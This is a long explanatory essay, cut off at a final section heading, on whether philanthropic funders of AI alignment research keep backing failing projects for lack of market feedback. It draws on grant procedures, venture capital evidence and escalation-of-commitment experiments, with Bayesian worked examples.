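# Does the absence of market feedback make nonprofit alignment funders back failing work for too long?

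## What is escalation of commitment, and who pays for alignment research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. AI companies do some of it in-house and governments fund some, but philanthropic foundations fund much of the work outside the companies. Unlike investors in a company, these foundations get almost no market feedback, meaning information from customers, new investors or buyers whose own money is at stake. This raises the suspicion that foundations keep funding failing alignment work for too long, an error that organisational psychologists call escalation of commitment.

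In a hypothetical case, a foundation has given a small research group $2 million a year for three years to develop a method for reading an AI system's goals from its internal workings. The group has published papers, hired well and sent back hopeful reports. The method works on small models but not yet on large ones, for reasons the researchers can explain and expect to overcome. No one can tell from this record whether the approach works. The grant runs out in four months, and a programme officer must recommend either renewing it for three years or ending the funding.

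### Escalation and persistence

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action after evidence of failure, beyond what its prospects justify. The idea goes back to a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw. Persistence is the neutral term for continuing to fund something, whether or not that is a mistake. To show that persistence is escalation, one has to show that the evidence available at the time of the decision already justified stopping.

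Some made-up numbers for the invented group illustrate how one renewal can be justified and the next can be escalation. Suppose the officer initially thought the approach had a 20% chance of working, and that the foundation should drop it if the chance falls below 10%, because other grants would then do more good. Suppose also that a sound approach has a 50% chance of producing a decisive result in any three-year period, while an unsound one never produces any. By Bayes' rule, three years without a decisive result lower the chance that the approach works to about 11% (0.2 × 0.5, divided by 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8). The $6 million already spent does not enter the calculation. Because the chance is still above 10%, the officer should renew, even though nearly nine in ten such renewals will go to approaches that do not work. Another three years without a decisive result would lower the chance to about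 6%, and a second renewal would then be escalation.

No experiment failed between those two decisions, and the reports may have read much the same in year six as in year three. The only evidence against the approach was the time that had passed without a result, and a funder has to look for that kind of evidence.

A failed grant is therefore not evidence of escalation, since a funder who deliberately takes long odds should expect most of its grants to fail. Nor is a renewal, even if the project later collapses. Escalation can also go unnoticed, because a project with a 6% chance of success sometimes succeeds, and the officer who should have stopped funding it then looks far-sighted. To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs to know what the officer knew at the time and what else the money could have funded. Public records rarely include that much. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder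 in the field, posts basic information on its grants by default, broadly the purpose and the rationale, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*.

Funders also have a reasonable case for patience. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 scholars per cohort. The letter adds that many of the funder's most important grantees did not look promising at first. This deserves some weight, but it is weak evidence, because a funder can find such successes to list whatever its record with failures.

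### How a grant runs

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, describes how it decides on grants in *Grantmaking Process*. Except in open calls for applications, a grant usually starts when a staff member, the grant investigator, spots a person or organisation worth funding. After a first conversation, the investigator writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, an investigation follows, which typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. It covers the planned work, the case for its impact, the likely obstacles and the budget.

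The investigator then writes up the case for approval. According to the process page, the investigator's manager and senior leadership make that decision. The funder has since loosened the rule, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator (Coefficient Giving, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). In the last, formal stage, a separate body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, does the legal checks and pays. More than 99.5% of the grants that reach this stage with staff approval are funded, so in practice the decision rests with the investigator and whoever signs off.

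Coefficient Giving monitors its grants lightly once it has paid them. By default it asks for no formal written reports. The investigator commonly gets in touch every six months or so, by telephone or with a form, to ask about progress and problems. The law requires written reports for some grants, but those that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation collects play no part in renewal, and Coefficient Giving staff typically never see them. The programme officer in the invented case would therefore learn about the research group largely from conversations with the group.

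Most grants have an end date. A grantee with money left over from a restricted grant (one tied to a particular project) must return it or ask for an extension. If the grant is eligible for renewal, staff open a new investigation as the date approaches. This investigation is similar to the first but focuses on progress since the last grant, and it can be faster and simpler. Some funds skip the opening note to senior colleagues when the new grant is not much larger than the old one. The published procedure does not assign renewals to an investigator who had no part in the original grant.

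Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* describes in more detail how grants can end, though for an animal welfare team rather than an AI one. A one-off project simply ends, while an organisation that can apply again submits a budget, a list of accomplishments with evidence of progress towards its goals, and new goals for the next two years. When the team decides against renewal, it often pays an exit grant, which funds a final year at the same annual level to give the grantee time to adjust. This makes escalation harder to spot in payment records, because a funder who has recognised a failure and decided to stop may still pay for another year.

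Termination dates make the officer revisit the decision every two or three years, whether or not anyone wants to, which imposes more discipline than an open-ended commitment would. But they don't show whether the research works, so the officer still needs another source of information about that.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, instead relies on outside recommenders and a procedure called the S-process, which a newer platform, Lightcone Commons, has adopted. According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026), each participant draws a curve for every applicant showing how much good another dollar would do there, and the participants then take turns giving to whichever opportunity is highest on their own curves. On Lightcone Commons, funders can choose whose evaluations to follow or pick organisations themselves. Grantees in such a system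 are compared with rivals again in each round, but the comparison can be hurried. After serving as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Zvi (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had put in well over the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied on rules of thumb.

None of these procedures produces a price. A nonprofit can earn revenue by charging for courses, selling software or testing AI systems for a fee, and its managers learn something when a customer stops paying. But it cannot sell shares, because it has no owners who could receive its profits. Nobody can buy a tenth of the invented research group, so no new investor will ever offer half of what the last one paid. Coefficient Giving also supports for-profit companies when the project has a charitable purpose, and those companies may have shareholders.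 An ordinary grant still buys no stake, so the grantmaker who recommends it has nothing to sell if the work goes badly.

### Who pays, and how much

No official account of AI safety funding exists. The figures below are rough public estimates compiled from grant lists, announcements and a fair amount of guesswork. They cover all of AI safety, including policy work and the training of new researchers, not just alignment research.

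| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | For 2025, public grants from two of its funds |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | A staff member's figure for 2025; the first half of 2026, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | A guess from the $130M it has announced so far |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | For 2026, an announced range of $20–40M |
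| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | For 2026, its own stated plan |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | An announced programme; a guess for 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20M | The planned size of its first round |

Several smaller funders add a few million dollars each. Some money appears twice. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has begun to make grants itself. By these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied roughly three quarters of the total in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. The fall in its share depends mostly on the 2026 figures for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. Those figures are among the least certain in the table.

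The funders' own figures broadly agree with the estimates. For technical AI safety, security and building the field, Coefficient Giving counts $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, the latter somewhat below the $400 million estimate. Part of the gap may arise because one of the two funds behind the estimate also pays for work unrelated to AI. Coefficient Giving reports being on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, and in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* its staff expect about that much from Good Ventures alone, plus more from other donors they advise. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* puts its 2025 total at over $50 million, but that includes work on nuclear weapons, so the AI share must be smaller.

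Alignment research gets only part of this money. According to the chief executive's letter, Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave $157 million in more than 200 grants in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. That is the nearest figure for its alignment funding, but it also includes other technical work. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs the Alignment Project with partners that include companies and foundations. It has raised £27 million for the project and announced a first 60 grants. Coefficient Giving recently approved several times as much, $160 million, for a single new alignment organisation called Resolution.

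Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, provide most of the largest funder's money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts the foundation's assets at about $10 billion and Moskovitz's personal fortune at another $11 billion. This money does not depend on customers who could leave. Markets can still affect it, since Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of both Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth depends on AI. A crash in AI valuations would then shrink the grant budget for sound and failing projects alike, without helping anyone tell them apart.

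Few people make these decisions, too. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. At $1 billion a year, that is $17 million to $33 million per person. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its growth, and checking whether old grants have failed leaves less time for new ones. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues, among other things, that additional funders would make for a more effective coalition.

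Most of this money is also very new. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* guesses that all philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI portfolio, about as much as in all of 2025. Many of the largest grants will not come up for renewal until 2028 or 2029. So any record of how funders treat failing work comes from a time when the field was smaller and a mistaken renewal cost far less.

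The suspicion about alignment funders is that, because no outside event marks the failure of an alignment project, they recognise the failure late and keep funding the project until they do. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

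## Which market events force an investor to recognise failure?

A venture capital firm is the closest commercial equivalent to a grantmaker. It raises a fund from outside backers such as pension schemes and universities, buys stakes in young companies, and tries to sell those stakes before the fund's term ends. Several events along the way can contradict the firm's opinion of a company. Customers may leave or never appear, the company may run short of money and have to raise more, and it may be bought or close. Eventually, the backers want their money back. These events differ considerably in who judges the investment, when they do so, and how easily the firm can explain away a bad result.

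### Customers

Jason Crawford's *Organizational metabolism and the for-profit advantage* (The Roots of Progress) describes two loops of money that a business depends on. In the product loop, customers pay more for the product than it costs to make, and the company uses the surplus to keep operating. In the return loop, investors put in capital and get it back with a profit, which lets them invest again. A company that cannot keep the product loop going will eventually fail its investors too.

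A charity has both loops, but its beneficiaries usually pay nothing, so they cannot cut off the money by leaving. Donors supply the money, and in the best case they get evidence that the work did some good, which closes the product loop. But some donors give because of a moving story, a charismatic director or the prestige, and an organisation that satisfies them can survive indefinitely whether or not it helps anyone. Crawford argues this without data on how often the loop breaks. He concedes that businesses can have the same problem when buyers cannot judge what they are buying, and suggests nutritional supplements as an example.

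In alignment research, the feedback loop can fail even if the donor cares only about results. Funding depends on the donor's judgement of the work, and a donor who cannot tell whether a method for reading an AI system's goals is sound has little basis for that judgement.

A company's customers judge it all the time, and they have no reason to spare the investor's feelings. Their verdict is also the easiest to explain away, at least early on, when many start-ups have hardly any customers. A start-up with $3.6 million in the bank that spends $400,000 a month and earns $100,000 can last twelve months. If it loses half its revenue, it can last a little over ten. The founders may say, perhaps rightly, that the lost customers were the wrong ones for the product they are now building. But the company will need new money about seven weeks sooner, and whoever it asks will want to see the sales figures.

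### A new financing round

Start-ups raise money in rounds, typically every year or two, and negotiate a new share price with investors each time. If the company's value before the new money goes in is lower than its value after the previous round, investors call the new round a down round.

Suppose an investor pays $10 million for 25% of a company, which values the whole at $40 million. Later the company needs another $5 million, and the best offer, from an outside investor, values it at $15 million before the new money, or $20 million after. The new investor gets 25% of the company, and the first investor's stake shrinks from 25% to 18.75%. That stake is now worth $3.75 million, a loss of 62.5%. The whole loss comes from the lower valuation, which the outsider has backed with $5 million. Issuing the new shares did not add to it, since 25% of $15 million is also $3.75 million.

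This calculation ignores the special rights that usually come with such shares, which can matter a lot. One is a liquidation preference, the right to get one's money back in a sale before founders and staff get anything. If a buyer paid $20 million for the company the day after the down round, an ordinary preference would give the new investor $5 million and the first investor the full $10 million, leaving $5 million for everyone else. So the first investor has lost 62.5% by the earlier calculation but nothing if the preference is counted, and it can choose which figure to mention to its backers. It may also have anti-dilution protection, a right to extra shares if a later round is priced lower.

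Special rights can also hide a fall in value completely. The usual way to value a start-up is to multiply the price of its newest shares by the total number of shares, although older shares often carry weaker rights. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, measured how much difference this makes for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with a reported valuation above $1 billion. They collected the rights of each class of shares from the companies' legal filings, then used an option-pricing model to estimate each class's fair value from the price the newest investors had paid. Reported valuations averaged 48% above these estimates, and at 14 companies they were more than twice as high. By the same estimates, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

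Fair value here is a model's estimate, which depends on assumptions about how volatile such companies are and how soon they will be sold. Unicorns are also far from typical start-ups. In one of the paper's examples, SpaceX raised money in August 2008, after several failed launches, at a valuation 36% higher than in its previous round, having promised the new investors twice their money back. According to the 2017 draft by Gornall and Strebulaev, the company's fair value had meanwhile fallen by 67%. Venture funds commonly revalue their older shares at the newest price, so a round like that can appear in their accounts as a gain.

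A new round also brings in an outsider's opinion only if an outsider invests. In an inside round, the existing investors put up all the money. *Do VCs Use Inside Rounds to Dilute Founders?* (Broughman and Fried, 2012) studied 45 Silicon Valley companies that were sold in 2003 or 2004. Of their 90 follow-on rounds, 26 were inside rounds. Almost all the founders said that their investors had encouraged them to look for outside money, and with two exceptions the insiders funded a round alone only when outside money wasn't available on acceptable terms. Inside rounds were down rounds 58% of the time, against 25% for rounds with an outsider. The insiders therefore admitted to many losses, but they seem to have understated them. Valuations in the last round before the sale were generally close to the sale price when an outsider took part, but often more than twice the sale price when only insiders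 did.

Investors made a profit on the sale of four of the 21 companies that had at least one inside round, compared with 12 of the 24 that had none. Broughman and Fried suspect that insiders set high prices to avoid lawsuits from founders, which would not involve self-deception. The sample is small, comes from the years around the dot-com crash and leaves out companies that nobody bought.

The broad pattern does appear elsewhere. Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Inside Rounds and VC Returns*, found that companies with inside rounds were more likely to fail, less likely to reach the stock market and returned less money. The paper considers escalation of commitment, mismeasured returns and a shortage of capital as possible explanations, and the relationship survives these checks. That does not prove that the insiders should have stopped, because outsiders may have turned down the weaker companies.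 In that case, the outsiders' refusal was useful information that the insiders already had when they decided to invest.

But some inside rounds are a sign of confidence. Before Facebook bought WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014, the venture firm Sequoia had put more than $50 million into it in two unannounced inside rounds. Walk (2021), in *‘Inside Rounds’ Used to Be Bad. Sequoia & WhatsApp Changed Venture Forever*, argues that inside rounds looked like a last resort before the deal, and that afterwards people started asking why insiders would ever let outsiders into a good company. AVC's *On Getting An Outside Lead* (2014), a post on an investor's blog, gives the example of YouTube, where Sequoia seems to have led every round until the sale to Google. So an investor whose company cannot find outside money can now point to a respectable precedent for funding it again.

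### Sale, closure and the end of the fund

A sale leaves less room for dispute about what an investment is worth, because the investor receives an amount it can compare with what it paid. A closure is just as final, though no buyer sets a price and there may be little or nothing left to distribute. Broughman and Fried point out that closing a company forces its investors to write down their stake, which can make it harder to raise their next fund. Investors therefore have a reason to delay closing it.

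In *Managing Performance Signals Through Delay*, Chakraborty and Ewens (2018) looked for such postponement among venture firms raising new funds. Once a firm had its new fund, its write-offs doubled and it put more money into its weaker companies. Neither deliberate bundling of bad news nor the extra work of a new fund explained the pattern. Chakraborty and Ewens conclude that the firms were holding bad news back from their backers. The firms may have known which companies were failing, so this is much stronger evidence about when investors admit failure publicly than about when they recognise it themselves.

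Closures are also hard to date. Chakraborty and Ewens report in their appendix that most databases of venture deals give no explicit date for a failed investment, and Gornall and Strebulaev found companies still listed as active long after they had failed. How long failure takes also depends on the industry. In *IPOs, trade sales and liquidations*, Giot and Schwienbacher analysed the exits of 6,000 venture-backed companies and found that internet firms were the quickest to liquidate and biotech firms the slowest. Presumably a drug can stay promising for longer than a website can, and alignment research looks more like the drug in this respect.

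The last of these events comes from the fund's own backers. A venture fund has a fixed life, typically 12 years or more according to StepStone Group's *Is/isn’t the number of venture funds shrinking?*. Its managers are supposed to have sold everything and returned the proceeds to the backers by the end. In practice, funds run past that date. Loizos (2025), in *‘Our funds are 20 years old’*, reports that funds now last nearly twice as long as they used to, with billions of dollars stuck in start-ups that may never justify their 2021 valuations.

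Delay shows up in an investor's results as a lower annual return. A stake that triples over eight years has earned about 15% a year, while one that takes sixteen years to triple has earned about 7%. Bilanz's *Wenn die Venture Capital Mathematik nicht mehr aufgeht* (2026) makes a similar point about funds that look good on paper but pay out late. A foundation that waits sixteen years for a result has no comparable figure to publish.

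### Investors who carry on anyway

Investors don't always act on these signals. McGrath (2007), in *Venture Capitalists may not be so good at stopping failing projects*, summarises Isin Guler's study *Throwing good money after bad?*, which examined venture investments from one round to the next. Expected returns fell as the rounds went on, which should have made investors more willing to stop, but they became less likely to end an investment because of poor performance. Guler suggests that the reasons include internal politics, the wish to look good in front of colleagues, reluctance to admit defeat and the influence of money already spent.

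Some of this could be sensible, because later rounds are usually less risky than early ones and investors can reasonably accept a lower expected return for less risk. But in AVC's *MBA Mondays Reblog* (2015), a practitioner admits that most of the firm's follow-on investments to protect money already invested turned out marginal or plainly bad, despite having learned about sunk costs in business school. The post adds that venture capital is a small world in which reputation matters, so investors consider more than the return on the new money.

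Venture firms also differ in how well they end failing investments. *Pulling the Plug* (Guler, 2018) found that firms better at this performed better overall, whereas their handling of successful companies did not explain differences in performance. An earlier chapter, *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (Guler, 2007), found that characteristics such as industry experience and distance from the company helped to explain how firms treated their unsuccessful companies but not their successful ones. Guler infers that signs of failure are harder to read than signs of progress, which would help to explain why stopping takes skill. If this is true of companies with sales figures and share prices, it is probably even more true of a research group with neither.

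*On the Return to Venture Capital* (Jovanovic and Szentes, 2007) models venture capitalists as scarce, which makes them eager to drop a weak company and move on to the next. Grantmakers are scarce too, but this may make them more likely to keep funding weak work. When a funder monitors lightly and renews by a shortened procedure, continuing a grant can take less of an officer's time than finding a replacement.

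Investors can also stop too early. In Parry's model, venture funding is biased away from projects with long horizons, and Parry also notes that premature termination is a common result in models of venture contracts. Crawford, who otherwise wants as much as possible to be for-profit, thinks nonprofits are probably better at supporting basic research, since its economic value may take a generation to appear. An investor who had to show a return within a decade might well have dropped a sound alignment project along with the unsound ones. So even if foundations stop funding projects later than venture investors do, they aren't necessarily stopping too late.

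### The nearest equivalents in grantmaking

Each market event has some counterpart in the life of a grant, though something is always missing.

| Market event | Nearest equivalent for a research grant | What the equivalent lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Customers stop paying | Other researchers or AI companies stop using the group's methods | Lost income, since the users paid nothing |
| An outsider prices a new round | A second foundation considers funding the group | A valuation, and usually a public record of any refusal |
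| Insiders pay for a round themselves | The same foundation renews its grant | A valuation, and other shareholders who could object to it |
| A buyer takes over, or the company closes | The group merges, disbands or loses its staff to an AI company | Proceeds to compare with what the funder paid |
| The venture fund ends | The grant reaches its end date | Backers who expect their money back |

An ordinary grant renewal most resembles an inside round, because the people who paid last time decide whether to pay again, using information they gathered as supporters. But investors in an inside round must still value the company, and founders can sue if they think the value is unfair. A renewal only sets a budget. If the foundation in the invented case renews at $2 million a year, that figure reflects salaries and computing costs, and would be the same whether the officer thought the approach had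 a 60% chance of working or a 6% chance.

A second foundation could act as the outsider, since it would be risking money it could have spent elsewhere. But its refusal is hard to interpret, because it may lack the staff to investigate or may assume that the first funder will meet the group's needs. There are also few second foundations to ask, since Coefficient Giving supplies most of the money. The S-process involves people who did not make the original grant, and it produces numbers for the value of further money. But those numbers are opinions, and a recommender who gets them wrong loses no money of their own.

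Evidence from venture capital suggests that an outsider with money at stake matters most. Prices that insiders set alone differed most from the eventual sale price, and whether a new investor joined predicted how companies fared. The money matters because an outsider who overpays bears the loss, unlike one who only expresses confidence.

A deadline also helps force investors to recognise failure, provided they cannot move it. A company that runs out of cash has to find someone to fund it, whatever its existing investors would prefer, whereas investors delay write-offs until they have raised their next fund. A valuation lets anyone compare what an investor paid with what the stake is worth now, although deal terms can inflate it. Grants already have end dates, but when a grant ends, the grant officer has no outside offer to consider and no valuation to compare with the money already spent.

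## Why would missing feedback lead a funder to keep paying?

Researchers who study escalation have offered several reasons why people keep paying for a failing project, and missing feedback plays a different part in each. One is self-justification, where the officer who chose the grant wants it to have been a good choice and pays more to make it one. Another is that the results are ambiguous, so the officer cannot tell failure from slow progress. A third reason does not require any misjudgement, because weak evidence takes years to add up and a project that was a mistake to start can still be worth finishing.

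These explanations predict different things. If officers keep paying to justify their original decisions, a successor with no stake in those decisions should end failing grants sooner. If the results are ambiguous, a successor will find them just as hard to interpret, and only clearer results will help. If the evidence is weak, even an officer with perfect judgment will end failing grants late.

### Self-justification

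*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) describes the experiment that started this field. In it, 240 business students each played an executive at a company with falling earnings. The company could put an extra $10 million into research and development at one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students chose the division themselves, and others read that someone else had chosen it. The case then jumped ahead five years. Half of the students saw figures in which the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and half saw the reverse. All the students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

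Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) report in *Escalation Bias* that students who had made the first choice and saw it go badly gave their division 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million), while those who saw it go well gave 46.0% (about $9.2 million). The gap was smaller among students who had not made the first choice, which suggests that people spend more on a failing project partly to defend their own decision. Staw (1981) wrote in a review, *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, that people can often recover a loss by putting more into the same course, so one commitment leads to the next.

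Staw's result supports the suspicion about foundations less than it first appears to. His students had five years of sales and earnings as feedback, and those who saw bad figures invested more than those who saw good ones. Taken literally, this implies that a funder who never hears bad news has nothing to justify, so missing feedback should weaken the effect. Applying self-justification to foundations also requires assuming that officers half know when a grant is failing, and that they couldn't explain the failure away if they saw a market price. These assumptions are plausible, but Staw did not test them.

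Armstrong and colleagues doubt that the students made a mistake. The case gave past sales and profits but no way to work out what the next dollar would earn in either division, so a student could defend investing in either one. A division that is losing money may need more investment. In one version of the experiment that Armstrong and colleagues ran, 78 of 127 students said afterwards that they would have liked more information.

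Those versions moved the decision from research and development to advertising and product design, and every participant made the first choice. Across seven comparisons with 365 people, participants put an average of 54.1% of the money back into a division that had done badly and 55.2% into one that had done well. The change of setting may explain why this differs from Staw's result. But Armstrong and colleagues mention an earlier replication that kept Staw's setting and tested only students who had made the first choice and seen it turn out badly. Those students reinvested 46%, far below Staw's 64.8%.

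Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), repeated Staw's original case in Polish with 365 people. Participants gave more to successful divisions than to failing ones, and who had made the first choice had no detectable effect. Unlike Staw, the researchers didn't ask those responsible for the first choice to write a brief explanation of it, which may matter because the theory is about justification.

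Other attempts have had mixed results. FORRT's replication register entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists the Polish failure and one mixed result. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the stricter methods of experimental economics. How their subjects reacted to bad news depended on whether they had made the initial investment and whether the news came with a financial loss. If financial loss helps trigger self-justification, a disappointing grant may trigger less of it than a disappointing investment, because the grant leaves no loss in anyone's accounts.

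Self-justification probably happens under some conditions, but nobody can say with confidence how strong it is or when it appears. The finding is too uncertain to show by itself that alignment funders back failing work for too long.

### Ambiguous results

Because Staw's case had no right answer, Bowen (1987) had earlier proposed a rival explanation. *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action* argued that research on escalation may never have studied projects that had truly failed. In Bowen's view, participants saw equivocal feedback, which they could reasonably read as either success or failure, so carrying on was one sensible response. The project looks like an obvious failure only to someone who already knows how it ended. This explanation became known as decision dilemma theory.

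Bowen tested how unclear feedback affects investment by giving 208 students an investment task. He varied how predictable the pattern of results was and whether students had criteria for judging the results. Students who saw the situation as clearly bad stopped investing, while those who found it unclear put in more. Students with criteria reinvested less when the results seemed to fall short of those criteria.

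Part of this evidence is weak because it relies on how the students perceived their situation. Someone who badly wants to continue may see ambiguity where a neutral person sees failure. In that case, the perceived ambiguity is a result of self-justification rather than a separate explanation for continuing. An experimenter can avoid this problem by controlling the ambiguity directly.

Hantula and Bragger (1999), in *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, used a game about marketing a software product to test how earlier feedback affects later spending. In the first phase, some participants received clear feedback and others equivocal feedback, and half of each group also had a standard to judge it by. In the second phase, everyone received the same bad results, so differences in spending could be traced to the first phase. Participants who had received equivocal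 feedback increased their spending, while those who had received clear feedback did not. Having a standard reduced the increase.

Bragger, Bragger and colleagues (1998), in *Hyteresis and Uncertainty*, measured something similar in more detail. They had 155 psychology students play the marketing chief of a drug company, who could put up to $10,000 into a new product each round and could quit at any time but not re-enter. The product made a profit in the first two rounds, then lost an average of $5,000 a round whatever the student did. The losses were steady for half of the students (a standard deviation of about $1,800) and erratic for the other half (about $4,900, with an occasional small profit). Half of each group could also pay $3,000 in any round for a summary of results so far and general remarks about the market ahead.

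| Results | Information on sale? | Average total spent | Average rounds before quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady losses | Yes | $37,567 | 7.3 |
| Erratic losses | Yes | $48,142 | 9.2 |
| Steady losses | No | $51,562 | 11.3 |
| Erratic losses | No | $69,500 | 16.2 |

Students with erratic losses spent about a third more than those with steady losses. Students who could not buy information spent over 40% more than those who could, even though the second group's total includes what they paid for it. Both effects are modest, with correlations of 0.19 for erratic results and 0.24 for the lack of information. The larger accounts for about 6% of the variation in spending, so most of the variation came from something else, presumably differences between the students.

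The running totals in the game make the students' behaviour look more reasonable. After six rounds, a student with steady losses was down $8,200, counting the two profitable rounds at the start. One with erratic losses was down only $1,800 and had been slightly ahead a round earlier. The two series had nearly the same long-run average, but a student in the middle of the erratic one had good reason to wait another round or two. That excuses some of the extra spending, but not investing as late as round sixteen.

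It is less clear why the information helped. Students who bought it more often spent less in total (a correlation of -0.39), but they chose whether to buy it, and a cautious student might both buy more information and quit earlier. The option to buy was assigned at random, so its effect is more trustworthy. But some of that effect may have come from asking students every round whether they wanted information, which made them stop and think. Bragger and colleagues cite an experiment by Conlon and Parks in which people who were prompted to request information escalated less, even though they never received it.

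Bragger, Bragger and colleagues (2003), in *When Success Breeds Failure*, found the same two effects and a third. Some participants had played a more profitable version of the game six weeks earlier. They later put more into a failing investment than they had put into the successful one, perhaps because success had taught them that it was worth persisting. A funder whose best-known grants began as unpromising bets has been taught the same lesson, and may apply it to projects that don't deserve it.

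### What the games leave out

Most of these participants were students playing for course credit, and the average student in the 1998 game finished in under seven minutes. An officer who renews a grant every two or three years might make four such decisions about a research group in a decade. The students also saw their results in dollars and could easily tell a profit from a loss, whereas the officer hears the researchers describe how they think the work is going. On Bowen's theory, this should make the officer slower to stop than any of the students.

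Other omissions from the 1998 game would make funders quicker to stop. A student who quit had nothing else to do with the money, because quitting ended the experiment. A grant officer who stops funding one group can fund another, and Coefficient Giving's officers have more applicants than they have time for. They also do this for a living, and some may have learned to distrust their own hopes for a project. But experience doesn't always help. The venture capitalists in Guler's study became less likely to stop investing because of poor performance as the rounds went on.

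The students also had no colleagues or grantees to impress. Umphres (2020), a Harvard dissertation, reports four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults on how observers judge a decision-maker who continues after a prior investment. Observers rated people who continued as more competent, warm and confident than people who stopped, but the ratings reversed when there had been no prior investment. An officer who cares about a reputation for good judgement could therefore have a reason to continue even without self-deception or ambiguous evidence, and the foundation would still be escalating its commitment.

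Because of these gaps, the games cannot show whether grantmakers escalate, or by how much. They do show that ambiguous results can make people slower to stop, even when they are strangers to the project with no career at stake and no friends on the research team.

### Stopping late without bias

A funder can also stop late even when it weighs all the evidence correctly. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) presents a computer model of repeated funding decisions in which "escalation" appears although nobody makes an error. A simpler calculation with Bayes' rule gives the same result and shows how much that result depends on the quality of the feedback.

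Suppose the officer in the invented case starts with a higher estimate than before, a 30% chance that the research agenda will work. The bar for renewal is still 10% and the grant still costs $2 million a year, but the group now sends a report every year, and every report is disappointing. How fast the officer should lower this estimate depends on how often an agenda that does work would produce disappointing reports.

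Assume that an agenda that doesn't work produces a disappointing report in 80% of years. If one that works does so in only 40% of years, each disappointing report halves the odds that the agenda works. Those odds start at 30 to 70, or about 0.43. They fall to 0.21 after one disappointing report (an 18% chance) and to 0.11 after two (a 9.7% chance). The officer should stop after two years, having spent $4 million.

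Now suppose an agenda that works would also disappoint in 72% of years, because the hard part comes first and success would only show late. A disappointing report is then 0.9 times as likely if the agenda works as if it doesn't. The first such report lowers the chance that the agenda works from 30% to just under 28%, and after twelve the chance is still 10.8%. It falls below the bar, to 9.8%, only after the thirteenth, when the foundation has spent $26 million.

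| How often a working agenda disappoints | Compared with one that doesn't work | Disappointing reports needed to stop | Spent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of years | 0.5 times as likely | 2 | $4M |
| 56% of years | 0.7 times as likely | 4 | $8M |
| 64% of years | 0.8 times as likely | 7 | $14M |
| 72% of years | 0.9 times as likely | 13 | $26M |

The officer in the last row is not attached to the grant and reads the reports correctly. Every renewal is worth making on the evidence available at the time. But if the agenda does not work, the foundation still spends $22 million more than it would have with better feedback.

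The calculation overstates the effect of weak evidence, because a real series of reports is rarely all bad. With the 72% figure, an encouraging report is 1.4 times as likely from an agenda that works as from one that doesn't, so one encouraging report cancels slightly more than three disappointing ones. One good year in four is therefore enough to keep the grant going more or less indefinitely. The calculation also treats every report as new evidence. If the group gives the same reason for slow progress every year, the fifth report adds little to the fourth, and thirteen reports would not be enough.

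An economist might object that the officer should wait even longer. Bragger and colleagues took their 1998 hypotheses from the work of Avinash Dixit, who studied firms that stay in an unprofitable business. A firm that leaves must pay the cost of entry again to return, so if conditions might improve, it can make sense to tolerate moderate losses for a while. Defunding a research group is also hard to reverse, because the people who understand its method will take other jobs once the money stops, and a later funder would have to find or train new ones.

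But waiting is most valuable when it will show whether the agenda works. A year that moves the officer's estimate of that chance from 30% to 28% resolves almost none of the uncertainty, so the value of waiting is a poor reason to renew on weak reports. Paying for stronger evidence may be better. Suppose a working agenda would fail an outside test only a quarter as often as one that doesn't work. A single failure would lower the officer's estimate from 30% to 9.7%, and even at $1 million the test would cost half as much as another year of the grant. Such tests may not exist for alignment research. Where they do, an officer who reads every report correctly can still waste money by never commissioning one.

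The possible value of waiting complicates any study of why businesses close late, as Elfenbein, Knott and Croson (2017) explain in *Equity stakes and exit*. They avoided the problem by using a laboratory experiment with a well-defined best moment to quit. To calculate that moment for an alignment grant, people would first have to agree on figures like the 72% above, and careful people could easily disagree about those.

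### Paying to finish a project

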